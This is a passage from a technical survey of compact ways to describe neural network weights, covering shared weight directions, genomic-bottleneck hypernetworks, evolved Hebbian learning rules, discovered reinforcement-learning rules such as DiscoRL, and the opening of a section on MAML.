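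The researchers kept 16 directions per layer for about 500 vision transformers. Rebuilding the networks from these directions lowered scores from 94.4% to 94.1% for networks used to find the directions, and from 91.3% to 87.8% for other networks. The method also worked on 500 LoRAs, small sets of added weights that adapt a large model to a task. On nine tasks left out of the analysis, the original LoRAs scored 73.7 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. Rebuilt versions scored 55.8 when the directions came from 50 other LoRAs and 72.3 when they came from 450.

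These are useful ways to store many related models, but most of the models were related from the start. All 500 LoRAs adapt the same language model, Mistral-7B. The vision transformers are listed as fine-tuned versions of one model, vit-base-patch16-224, which their owners had trained further on their own images. The Llama and Flan-T5 models were fine-tuned too. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so models with a common ancestor will resemble each other even if the architecture has no preferred directions.

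Common ancestry may also explain why the rebuilt vision transformers still worked. Kaushik and colleagues left the first and last layers out of the analysis, so each network kept its own output layer. A pretrained network with a suitable output layer can often classify new kinds of images well, even if the layers in between lose most of the changes from fine-tuning. The LoRA results are harder to dismiss, because LoRAs rebuilt from the leftover directions did far worse. The leading directions therefore matter for adapting Mistral-7B, but this doesn't show that a separately trained language model would use them.

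A fair test needs networks that started from different random weights. Kaushik and colleagues analysed nine such ResNet-50 networks, trained on collections that included everyday objects, faces, medical scans and house numbers. For each network, they chose directions using only the other networks, keeping enough to cover 80% of the variation. Average accuracy on five of the datasets was 77.91%, compared with 81.00% for the original networks. The directions describe only the pattern inside a single filter, and a 3-by-3 filter has nine weights, so there can be at most nine directions. How strongly each filter uses each direction was still specific to the network, and recording this took about 2.1 million numbers per network in a related test on three of the datasets. The result suggests that convolutional filters tend to have similar shapes, which is a much weaker claim than that whole layers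 are alike.

They also trained 20 networks from scratch to generate one three-dimensional shape each. Here the analysis covered whole weight matrices. The rebuilt networks still produced recognisable shapes, but the average distance from the true shape rose from 0.051 to 0.087, and the method kept however many directions it needed to cover 95% of the variation.

*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) provides independent evidence for shared directions. It studied convolutional networks whose filters stayed fixed, so training changed only how the layers combined them. Networks trained on different image collections learned similar leading directions in a range of layers, as did networks that differed only in their starting weights. Networks trained on random labels learned directions that were similar to each other but different from those learned with real labels. So networks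 can share structure without a common ancestor, but the architecture alone doesn't determine that structure, since changing the labels changed the directions.

For transformers, there is a reason to expect the opposite. Consider two layers with no activation function between them, so that the output is $W_2W_1x$. For any rotation $R$,

$$W_2W_1=(W_2R^{-1})(RW_1).$$

Rotating the signals between the layers therefore changes both sets of weights without changing what the network computes. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine small Pythia-70m language models with different random seeds. Their internal signals differed by what looked like a completely random rotation. A tool trained to reconstruct one model's signals did worse on another's than guessing their average, but after a single rotation it worked almost as well as on the original model.

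McCann measured signals rather than weights, and only in small models. But if each transformer has its own randomly rotated coordinates, the weights that read and write those signals will point in unrelated directions even when two models have learned the same thing. Kaushik and colleagues matched weight matrices by shape without aligning their coordinates. That is enough for models with a common ancestor, because they inherit the same coordinates. They acknowledge that their mathematical argument doesn't prove universality, and that the idealised case in which it applies directly to weights is fine-tuning from shared weights. *Position* (2026), a paper on generating network weights with AI, calls the evidence for shared directions "still preliminary". For the large transformers in the study, common ancestry is the simpler explanation.

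## A small network that writes the weights of a large one

If the weights of a network follow a pattern, a short rule can produce them. Animals seem to rely on something similar. Spiders can build webs soon after birth and newly hatched turtles head for the sea, so the genome must supply much of the wiring for these behaviours. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. He called the genome's limited capacity to encode this wiring the "genomic bottleneck".

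*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares the capacity of the genome with the information needed to list a brain's connections. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every pair takes about 90,000 bits. Its genome has room for about 200 million, enough to list every connection. The human genome holds roughly $10^9$ bits, but the cortex has about $10^{10}$ neurons, and listing their connections would take at least $10^{15}$ bits. That is about a million times what the genome can hold, so the genome must contain rules for wiring.

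One such rule is "connect to your four nearest neighbours". A square grid of a million neurons wired this way has about two million connections. Naming the neurons at both ends of a connection takes 40 bits, so listing them all takes 80 million bits. The rule takes one line, even for a billion neurons. Real neurons can also find their partners by the chemical markers on their surfaces. But simple rules like these mostly produce repeated patterns, which do not explain a specific ability such as a rat's innate fear of the smell of foxes. Shuvaev and colleagues looked for short rules that produce networks able to do a particular task.

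### How the algorithm works

They used a second, much smaller network as the rule. Its input is a pair of binary labels, $b_i$ and $b_j$, for two neurons in the large network, and its output is the weight between them:

$$w_{ij}=g_\phi(b_i,b_j).$$

The symbol $\phi$ stands for the small network's weights. The small network generates all the weights of the large network, running once for every pair of connected neurons.

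For handwritten digits, the large network had 784 input pixels, 800 hidden units and 10 outputs, with 636,010 weights (including the constant added to each unit's sum). Each label had ten binary digits. A pixel's label used five digits for its row and five for its column, in a code where neighbouring positions differ by one digit. The hidden units were numbered from 1 to 800. Two small networks each wrote one layer of weights, and a third wrote the constants for the hidden units.

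Training alternated between the large network and the small ones:

1. Start the large network with random weights and train it briefly on the task, using 10,000 images.
2. Train the small networks to reproduce the large network's current weights from the labels, using about a sixth of those weights.
3. Replace all the weights of the large network with the ones the small networks produce.
4. Repeat from the brief training in step 1, for 500 rounds in total.

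The alternation matters because many sets of weights solve the task, but few of them follow a short rule. Step 1 moves the weights towards a solution, and step 3 moves them back to weights the small networks can express. The aim is to find weights that meet both conditions.

This procedure failed at first on a nine-layer network. The untrained small networks wrote such poor weights that no signal got through the large network, so gradient descent could not train it. Shuvaev and colleagues solved this by blending the weights the small networks wrote with the large network's own trained weights. In round $n$, the large network's own weights made up a share $e^{-n/20}$ of the blend, which fell to 37% after 20 rounds and to less than 1% after 100.

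### Why the small network can stay small

Giving each of $N$ neurons a different binary label takes $\log_2 N$ digits, so ten digits are enough for 1,024 neurons and twenty for a million. Doubling the number of neurons adds one digit to each label. The small network takes two labels as input, so it needs two more inputs, which add 60 weights if its first hidden layer has 30 units. Going from a thousand neurons to ten billion adds 24 digits per label and only 1,440 weights, while the number of possible connections grows by a factor of $10^{14}$.

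The minimum size the small network needs to distinguish the neurons therefore grows with $\log N$, but a network of that size may not produce useful weights. Like any short description, the small network can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of weights, and whether that fraction contains a good solution depends on the task.

Pruning, the usual way to shrink a trained network, deletes the least useful weights. Shuvaev and colleagues cite results in which it removed 90% of them with little loss of accuracy. But a pruned network also needs a record of which weights remain. For the digit network, that record alone would take about 300,000 bits if the surviving tenth followed no pattern. By comparison, the small networks that wrote the digit network's weights at 322-fold compression contain 1,973 numbers in all, or about 63,000 bits at 32 bits each. Even with sparse wiring, the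 cortex has too many connections to list in the genome. The researchers estimate that a list of only the existing connections would take about 260 terabytes.

### Results before any further training

The table shows the large network's accuracy on new images when it uses the weights written for it, without further training. A network with random weights gets about 10% right on both tasks.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy as written | Accuracy after ordinary training |
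|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST digits | 636,010 | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| MNIST digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,369,738 | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Shuffling the digit network's written weights reduced its accuracy to 10%, so its ability depends on where each weight goes. The shuffled network still learned markedly faster than one with ordinary random weights, which suggests that the range of values was also useful.

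The photograph network was convolutional, and the algorithm did not change that design. The small networks therefore did not have to learn locality or weight sharing, and the compression figures do not include the information needed to describe these two properties.

Shuvaev and colleagues also tested their method on two Atari video games. For BeamRider, in which the player shoots down enemy ships, the large network had about 3.3 million weights. With these compressed roughly 3,500-fold, to fewer than a thousand numbers, the network played its first games almost as well as a fully trained one. That was a fairly low standard, since several hundred games of ordinary training only doubled a random network's score. Space Invaders gave similar results.

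HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner that earns a reward for moving forward quickly. Its network has only 6,092 weights, so there was much less to compress. At 4.9-fold compression, it ran nearly as well on its first attempt as it ever did after training. Networks trained in the ordinary way often earned the reward in odd ways, such as making the runner tumble on its head or glide on its back, but the compressed networks produced only conventional running.

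The researchers then made gravity 50% stronger. The compressed network did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts, while an uncompressed network trained under normal gravity adapted much more slowly. The researchers think the odd gaits did not suit the new conditions and had to be unlearned. This fits the idea that a short description leaves no room for tricks that work in only one setting. However, compression will not always remove such tricks, because some are short, as colour was the simpler rule in the experiment with coloured digits.

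### What carried over to new tasks

A short rule for writing weights may not generalize to other tasks. Weights written for digits didn't help a network learn to classify the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST. It learned slightly more slowly than from random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. Shuvaev and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of both tasks, which a network can solve without learning much about images in general.

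Compression did not speed up learning on the original task either. On CIFAR-10, the compressed networks started at a higher accuracy, then followed the same learning curve as a network that had started from random weights and trained to that accuracy.

Transfer worked better from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers. Starting from all nine layers of an uncompressed CIFAR-10 network cut training from about 20 passes through the house-number data to one. Starting from the compressed version worked just as well, although it transferred about 92 times fewer parameters.

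The researchers then transferred only some of the layers and gave the others random weights. With only the first layer transferred, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed version. It was also faster with the first two layers transferred. Transferring the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. The early layers therefore contained features useful for both kinds of picture, and compression seems to have kept those features while dropping details specific to CIFAR-10. The last layers were equally compressed but were still specific to their task.

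### How far the comparison with biology goes

Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks with gradient descent, which evolution does not use, because it is much faster than trial and error over generations. A more serious difference from evolution is that the small network learns from weights that the large network acquired by training. In biological terms, the parents' experience would have to change the genes they pass on, which is Lamarckian inheritance. The researchers call this biologically unrealistic, but argue that the outcome can still resemble Darwinian evolution through the Baldwin effect, in which natural selection can gradually make a behaviour innate if learning it quickly helps animals survive.

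To show why evolution might favour innate ability, they used a simple model of survival,

$$p(t+1)=p(t)\,[1-\alpha(1-c(t))],$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of being alive at time $t$, $c(t)$ is accuracy on the task and $\alpha$ sets how dangerous mistakes are. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and nobody learns, an animal with 94% accuracy has a 94% chance of surviving ten steps, while one with 10% accuracy has a 39% chance. In their simulation, animals born competent replaced those that had to learn within several dozen generations. But the model nearly assumes this result, since accuracy is the only thing that affects survival. They acknowledge that it does not explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

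The compression is also far less than the brain would need. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, Koulakov says that the cortex can hold about 280 terabytes, so fitting that into the genome would take 400,000-fold compression. That is more than a hundred times the best figure for BeamRider. The ratio is not a very good measure of difficulty, though, because it depends on the size of the large network. The nearest-neighbour rule reaches any ratio if the grid is big enough. A better measure is how many specific abilities fit into a genome, but each experiment tested only one task.

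The gap may also be smaller than it looks. *Constructive connectomics* argues that treating the brain's wiring as an arbitrary table overestimates the information needed, because it counts many arrangements that a growing brain could never produce. As cells divide, related cells end up near each other with similar patterns of active genes. These patterns form gradients that growing nerve fibres can follow. On this account, growth supplies some of the wiring plan, so the genome does not have to specify it. The experiments therefore show that capable networks with short descriptions exist, at least for these tasks, but they do not show that evolution found such networks in a similar way.

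### Hypernetworks and pattern-producing networks

The idea of one network setting another's weights is older than the biological argument. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) traces it to 1992, when Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "slow" network that learned to change the weights of a "fast" one.

HyperNEAT, introduced by Kenneth Stanley and colleagues in 2009, is closer to the genomic bottleneck. HyperNEAT places the large network's neurons on a grid, as *Generative NeuroEvolution for Deep Learning* (2013) explains. A small compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) takes the coordinates of two neurons and returns the weight between them. HyperNEAT evolves the CPPN, starting from a population of very simple ones with random weights.

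Convolution is a special case of such a rule. Suppose the weight between a neuron at $(x_1,y_1)$ and one at $(x_2,y_2)$ depends only on the difference between their positions:

$$w=h(x_2-x_1,\;y_2-y_1).$$

This gives weight sharing, and if $h$ is zero for all but small differences, it gives locality too. A CPPN can represent this pattern but isn't restricted to it.

Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, replaced evolution with gradient descent. Their small network, which they called a hypernetwork, learns directly from the large network's error $L$:

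$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\phi}=\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}}\,\frac{\partial w_{ij}}{\partial\phi}.$$

For each weight in the large network, the formula multiplies the weight's effect on the error by the small network's effect on the weight, and adds up the products. The large network's weights always come from the small network, whereas in the genomic bottleneck the large network trains freely for a while before the small network is trained to match its weights.

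In one experiment, a hypernetwork with 801 weights received the coordinates of pixels and hidden units and generated the 200,704 weights between them. The resulting filters looked like those of a convolutional network, although nothing in the design required this. Accuracy on MNIST was 93.5%, compared with 98.5% for ordinary training, and the layer was compressed about 250-fold. Eight years later, Shuvaev and colleagues reached a similar accuracy of 94% at 322-fold compression. This was a modest advance on digits, although Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory describes the newer algorithm's compression levels as "thus far unseen in AI". The newer work adds more in its tests of transfer and its results in games and running.

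Ha and colleagues considered 93.5% rather poor and stopped using coordinates. They gave each layer one or more short lists of learned numbers and used one hypernetwork to turn all the lists into filters. On CIFAR-10, this reduced a convolutional network from 2.236 million weights to 148,000, while the error rose from 5.66% to 7.23%. They described the method as relaxed weight sharing because the same hypernetwork generates every layer's filters, but the filters can differ between layers.

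Researchers now use hypernetworks for more than compression. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes hypernetworks that take a description of a task or architecture as input, so that one hypernetwork can supply weights for a whole family of networks. Work on the evolutionary approach also continues. *Bio-Inspired Palette Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026) describes CPPNs with a second output that chooses each unit's activation function. *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs* (2023) describes a system that grows a three-dimensional pattern step by step and then reads it as a table of weights, which is closer to how a brain develops.

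### Random wiring between cell types

Brain development is partly random, so the same genome can produce differently wired brains. Lachi, Huang and colleagues, in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, added this to the genomic bottleneck in late 2024. They sort the neurons into types and store a mean $\mu_{ij}$ and a variance $\sigma_{ij}^2$ for each pair of types. Every weight from a neuron of type $i$ to one of type $j$ is then a random draw from

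$$\mathcal{N}(\mu_{ij},\,\sigma_{ij}^2),$$

the bell curve with that mean and variance. A layer connecting 1,000 neurons to another 1,000 has a million weights. With 20 types on each side there are 400 pairs, so 800 numbers describe the whole layer.

The number of neuron types controls how much information about the task the starting weights can contain. A single type gives ordinary random starting weights, while one type per neuron gives every weight its own distribution, as in the Bayesian neural networks described earlier.

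On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the original, deterministic method was more accurate at low compression, and the random method was more accurate at high compression. Lachi and colleagues conclude that randomness may be most useful to animals with large brains, but two image tasks are weak evidence for this. On simulated running tasks, the random method earned less reward than an ordinary network, about 75% as much with a four-legged "ant" and 45% with HalfCheetah, even with as many types as hidden units. Reward fell gradually as the number of types shrank, then sharply at around 16.

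They also drew 100 networks for a simulated walking robot and tested each on rough ground and on stairs. Some did well on one and badly on the other, which the researchers interpret as specialisation for different environments. But the correlation between the two scores was 0.065, practically zero, and a trade-off between the terrains should make it negative. The result does show useful variety, since a varied population is more likely to include some good walkers for either terrain.

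Sampled ant networks also earned more on average than the "mean network", in which every weight equals its $\mu_{ij}$. Lachi and colleagues explain that the loss is higher at the centre of the distribution than on average around it, and prove that training can lead to such places. Another, simpler reason is probably that all neurons of one type receive identical weights in the mean network and so compute the same thing, while random draws make them differ. With 64 types, a layer of 128 units in the mean network would work like one of 64.

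### One rule for many modules

In June 2026, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues applied the idea to memory in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. Their large network receives zeros and ones, one at a time, and must report whether the last $n$ digits contain an odd or even number of ones, for every $n$ up to a limit $N$. In a second task, it must report whether the latest digit matches the one $n$ steps earlier.

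The network consists of modules of 20 to 80 neurons. The researchers trained one module for $N=2$ until it was more than 98% accurate, then fixed its internal weights and added a copy for $N=3$, and so on. This resembles reservoir computing, in which the internal connections stay fixed and training changes only the output weights. Copying the links between modules had failed in earlier work, so these links have to vary. With 80 neurons per module, each link has 6,400 weights, and reaching $N=40$ takes 38 links, or 243,200 weights.

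Hamidi and colleagues compared training these weights directly with having a small network write them. The small network takes as input the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the module number. It needs at most about 3,000 numbers in the largest case, and hardly grows as $N$ rises. However, each neuron has its own list of ten learned numbers instead of a binary label, so its size grows in proportion to the number of neurons in a module rather than to the logarithm of that number.

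Both methods solved tasks of equal difficulty, but with very different weights. The average correlation between links in different modules was 0.05 to 0.14 when the links were trained directly and 0.67 to 0.90 when the small network wrote them. The small network nearly copied one link throughout, but kept some variation, which exact copying had lacked. Near-copies suit the odd-or-even task because each added digit requires the same operation.

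The written networks also withstood random changes to their weights better, mainly when the modules had fewer than 60 neurons. This comparison is less secure because the researchers added noise of the same absolute size to both kinds of network, although their weights differed in scale. If the written weights were larger, the same noise would disturb them proportionally less. The small network was more sensitive to its own starting weights, and some runs took much longer than others to start improving.

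None of these studies separates the benefit of imitating biology from the benefit of a short description. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) has the same limitation in its study of networks grown from a compact artificial genome. These networks were competent 8.4 times as often as randomly wired ones, and their wiring affected performance more than the rule that adjusted their weights during use. But the random sample contained only 65 competent networks, its weights came from a different distribution, and the study did not compare the genome with HyperNEAT or any other compact encoding.

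## A few shared learning rules in place of many separate weights

A compact description of a network can specify how the weights change and let experience determine their values. Gradient descent does this by applying one procedure to every weight, but people designed that procedure and it requires an error to reduce. In the experiments below, a search finds the learning rule.

Several of them use Hebbian rules, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which a connection changes according to the activity at its two ends. The simplest version strengthens a connection whenever both units are active together. The general formula is

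$$\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,(A\,o_io_j+B\,o_i+C\,o_j+D).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $o_i$ and $o_j$ are the units' outputs. The coefficient $A$ sets how strongly the weight responds to joint activity, $B$ to the sender's activity and $C$ to the receiver's. $D$ adds a constant drift, and $\eta$ scales the whole change.

The rule updates a weight without using an error or a reward. For example, a weight might start at 0.30, with $\eta=0.1$, $A=2$, $B=-0.5$, $C=0.4$ and $D=0.1$. If the sender's output is 0.6 and the receiver's is 0.5, the bracketed sum is 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the weight rises by 0.06 to 0.36. If the receiver's output is −0.5 instead, the sum is −0.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −1, so the weight falls by 0.10 to 0.20.

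### Random networks that learn to walk

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, gave every connection its own five coefficients and searched for coefficients that would let a simulated four-legged robot walk. The search worked as follows:

1. Take the current list of coefficients, $h$, and make 500 copies, adding small random changes $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to each.
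2. Give each copy a network with new random weights and let it control the robot for 1,000 time steps. The rules change the weights at every step.
3. Measure the distance $F$ that each copy walks, and move $h$ towards the changes that did well:

$$h\leftarrow h+\frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F(h+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i.$$

4. Repeat with the new $h$.

The distance guides the search, but the network never receives it. During its 1,000 steps, the network adjusts its weights using only its sensor inputs and learning rules, and the weights reached good values after 30 to 80 steps.

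The search used an intact robot and one with a damaged right front leg. The intact robot walked 1,051 units with Hebbian networks and 1,604 with networks whose fixed weights came from the same kind of search. The damaged robot walked 1,019 units with Hebbian networks and 1,431 with fixed-weight ones. With a damaged left front leg, which neither search had included, the robot walked 452 units with the Hebbian network and 68 with the fixed-weight one. In a car-racing game, the Hebbian networks scored 872 and the fixed-weight ones 711.

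The walking distances come from the best networks of a single search, tested on only one unseen injury. Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, repeated the experiment with four training bodies and tested on a robot with front legs 50% longer. The Hebbian network averaged 364 units (standard deviation 131) and the fixed network 202 (standard deviation 174). In car racing, fixed networks also coped well with the condition left out of training. The advantage of adapting is therefore less certain than the first result suggested.

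These rules are also not compact, since the walking network has 12,288 weights but 61,440 rule coefficients, five times as many. Palm and colleagues asked whether such a network has learned to learn, or whether each rule only encodes something specific to its own connection. For example, a rule with $A$, $B$ and $C$ at zero changes its weight in a preset direction regardless of the robot's sensor readings, so a list of such rules is in effect a list of weights.

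### Merging many rules into few

If separate rules let a network memorise its training conditions, sharing rules should improve generalisation. Palm and colleagues tested this by learning a small set of rules together with the assignment of rules to connections, but the method failed. With 384 rules, one for every 32 connections, the robot moved 2 units on its ordinary body, compared with 928 when each connection had its own rule. Using fewer rules was no better, and the method also failed at car racing.

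Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, succeeded with the same number of rules. They began with one rule per connection and, at intervals during the search, replaced each group of similar rules with a single rule. This reduced the walking network's rules from 12,288 to 384 and its coefficients from 61,440 to 1,920. The merged rules were more robust than the separate ones when tested on legs that the search had not used.

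So 384 rules are enough, and the earlier attempt failed because the search did not find a good solution. Palm and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem, since it is hard to improve a rule before it has connections to act on, and hard to assign connections to rules that do nothing useful yet. In their runs, the assignment of connections to rules stayed close to random.

The merged result is less impressive than it looks for two reasons. Fixed-weight networks did about as well on 30 unseen leg variations when Pedersen and Risi trained them with added noise, so a simpler method can provide similar robustness. The count of 1,920 coefficients also leaves out which rule each connection uses. Choosing among 384 rules takes about 8.6 bits per connection, or about 105,000 bits in total if the assignment follows no pattern. The coefficients take about 61,000 bits at 32 bits each, so with both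 included, merging shrinks the description about 12-fold instead of 32-fold.

### Coefficients that belong to units

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, avoided the need for such a record by attaching the coefficients to units. Each connection's coefficient is the product of one number from its sender and one from its receiver:

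$$A_{ij}=a_i\,a'_j,$$

and likewise for $B$, $C$ and $D$. If the sender's number is 2 and the receiver's is 0.5, then $A_{ij}=1$. A layer connecting $n$ units to $m$ others needs $4(n+m)$ numbers instead of $4nm$. The scale factor $\eta$ becomes a signal that the network computes from its own activity and applies to a whole layer, loosely modelled on dopamine neurons.

Each agent had to find a hidden goal in a maze while seeing only the nine squares around it. Every maze was new, and the agent had eight attempts at it, so it had to learn the layout along the way to perform well. Its weights were set randomly before the first attempt, and it received its latest reward as an input. The network had 5,056 changeable weights and 64 activity values, or 5,120 adaptive variables in all. The search had to find 1,347 numbers for the decomposed version, including a fixed output layer, and 20,743 for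 the version with a separate rule for each connection.

| Task and rules | Weights set by the rules | Coefficients in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Car racing, one rule per connection | 91,328 | 456,640 |
| Walking, one rule per connection | 12,288 | 61,440 |
| Walking, merged rules | 12,288 | 1,920 |
| Mazes, one rule per connection | 5,056 | 20,224 |
| Mazes, decomposed rules | 5,056 | 828 |

At this size, the decomposed rules did best of all the Hebbian-type rules tested, although separate rules can express everything decomposed ones can and more. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger set of coefficients is harder to search and may overfit the training mazes. They also tried merging, but only once rather than repeatedly, and it did less well in the two smaller maze sizes.

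An LSTM, a network that keeps its weights fixed and stores information in its internal activity, did slightly better than the Hebbian rules in 9-by-9 mazes and worse in larger ones. The LSTM stopped improving around the third attempt, while the best Hebbian networks were still improving at the eighth in 21-by-21 mazes.

Fewer coefficients did not always help. Halving the number of units in the decomposed network left 707 numbers to search and made the network clearly worse. A network with only 16 units and separate rules had 2,119 numbers to search and did very well in the smaller mazes. The results favour a moderately compact rule acting on many weights, but they come from two searches per method and one kind of task.

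### One pair of parameters for a grown network

At the far end of this scale, every connection follows the same rule. In April 2026, *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* tested this on networks that a genome of 54 numbers had grown from a single cell. Simulated chemicals spread across a grid and determine where cells divide, which become neurons and where their fibres go. Once growth is complete, all the weights change according to

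$$\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,x_ix_j-\lambda w_{ij},$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the activities at the two ends and $\lambda$ makes weights decay. So 56 numbers describe both the wiring and the learning.

The researchers grew 50,000 networks from random genomes and tested them on balancing a pole on a moving cart, a task with a maximum score of 500. They tried 75 pairs of $\eta$ and $\lambda$ on each network and kept the pair that scored best. More than 95% of the networks scored below 200 without plasticity, and their best pairs raised their average score by only 2.2 points. Networks that already scored 350 to 450 gained an average of 60.6 points. The researchers concluded from these results that wiring matters more than plasticity.

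For most competent networks, the best $\eta$ was negative, which weakens connections between units that are active together. The study's evidence suggests that this weakening prevents runaway growth of the weights. Plasticity also helped networks adapt. When gravity doubled partway through a run, 88 to 90% of the networks in the 350–450 group did better with plasticity than without it.

But the best pair differed from network to network. Using a single pair for the whole population lost 86% of the possible gain in the 350–450 group, compared with 40% for randomly wired networks with similar scores. So all the connections in one network can share a rule that doesn't suit other networks.

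Evolving the two plasticity parameters along with the genome did not improve the final scores. On the pole task, evolution reached a perfect score within two generations with or without them. On Acrobot, which involves swinging up a two-link pendulum, evolution found wiring that could cope with a sudden change in weight without plasticity. According to the study, 200 generations may have been too few to exploit plasticity, both tasks are simple, and it tested no task with rare rewards. Its plasticity rule is also deliberately minimal. Najarro and Risi's richer rules built working weights from random ones, so the finding that wiring matters most may not hold for every kind of plasticity.

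### A reinforcement learning rule found by machine

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that bring reward. Human experts designed its standard algorithms. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Junhyuk Oh, Matteo Hessel and colleagues searched for one automatically. The search used only toy environments, but the algorithm it produced also achieved non-trivial performance on Atari games.

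In *disco rl*, published in *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger version, a rule called DiscoRL that is itself a neural network. It takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input, and outputs targets for what the agent should have done and predicted. Gradient descent then moves the agent's outputs towards these targets. The meaning of some predictions is not fixed in advance, so the search can determine what is useful to predict.

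The search adjusts the weights of this rule network, which start at random. Many agents learn in parallel, each in its own environment and all with the same rule. The software measures their performance, traces the effect of the rule's weights on it back through the agents' updates, and changes the weights to improve it. Asystemoffields lists 754,778 weights for *disco-103*, a converted copy of the published rule. That is far more than any of the merged or decomposed rules contain, and far longer than a hand-written algorithm. But the same weights can train agents of any size, with no list assigning rules to connections.

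Oh and colleagues first used 57 Atari games to find a learning rule, Disco57. They then used it, unchanged, to train new agents on ProcGen, whose game levels are randomly generated, and on DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. Adding these two collections to the search produced a second rule, Disco103, and they tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, three games that neither search had used. They report that the discovered rule, which they call DiscoRL, matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, including some outside the search, and that more varied environments produced a stronger rule. The rule also worked for agents much larger than those used to find it.

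### Tests and successors in 2026

In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) examined the memory that Disco103 carries from one update to the next. In Catch, a simple game with a paddle and a falling ball, agents still learned well when Luo multiplied all rewards by values from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, they learned well only with multipliers of 1 or more. The memory apparently helps Disco103 adjust to the scale of the rewards, an adjustment a designer would otherwise have to make.

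Luo concludes that another apparent strength of Disco103 came from its stored data, not from the rule. When the controls in Catch were suddenly reversed, Disco103 recovered better than DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action and keeps a store of past experience to retrain on. But with stores of equal size, DQN did slightly better, and emptying the store when the controls changed widened its lead.

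*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used DiscoRL's search procedure but replaced the human-designed games with 16 made by random neural networks. One network determines how the game's state changes, and two others determine the rewards. The table gives average scores on six ordinary games after 4 million training steps, with five agents per method. Higher scores are better, and "untrained rule" means GREMLIN's rule network before the search.

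| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six tasks, including Acrobot and LunarLander, the only two that were not among the Atari games used to find Disco103. Disco103 is therefore not better everywhere. This does not contradict the *Nature* results, because Gaspard's agents were small, received short lists of numbers instead of images and trained for far fewer steps.

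GREMLIN's rule did better than its untrained version in all six games, so experience with random games produced some knowledge that transfers. But it did worse than DQN in all six. Gaspard could not tell whether this was because of too little training or too narrow a range of games. The search for the rule used 224.8 million steps, compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57.

Other researchers have changed the search method. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to drive an evolutionary search over learning rules. Candidate rules may change the error that training reduces, but not the agent's network or the optimiser, so any difference in performance comes from the rule.

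## Starting weights that carry the assumptions of an architecture

The searches in the previous section were for a better learning rule, and they left the starting weights random. One can also keep gradient descent and search for better starting weights, which might then carry the assumptions of an architecture. For example, a fully connected layer with 3.7 million weights computes exactly the same outputs as the 54-weight convolutional layer from the section on convolution if about 42,000 of its weights repeat the convolutional filters in the right places and the rest are zero.

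Training does not keep those copies equal. At the first step, each copy receives its own correction, based on the pixels at its position, so the layer is usually no longer exactly equivariant. Starting weights can therefore bias a layer toward convolution but cannot force it to remain convolutional. A small network can generate such weights, as in the genomic bottleneck, but the methods below find them by training on other tasks.

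### Two nested loops

Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced the best-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), in 2017. Its inner loop begins at the shared starting weights $\theta$ and takes one or a few steps of gradient descent on a single task. The outer loop measures the error of the resulting weights $\theta'$ on further examples of that task, and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce this error on average over many tasks $\tau$:

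$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[L_\tau^{\text{test}}(\theta')\bigr],\qquad \theta'=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla L_\tau^{\text{train}}(\theta).$$

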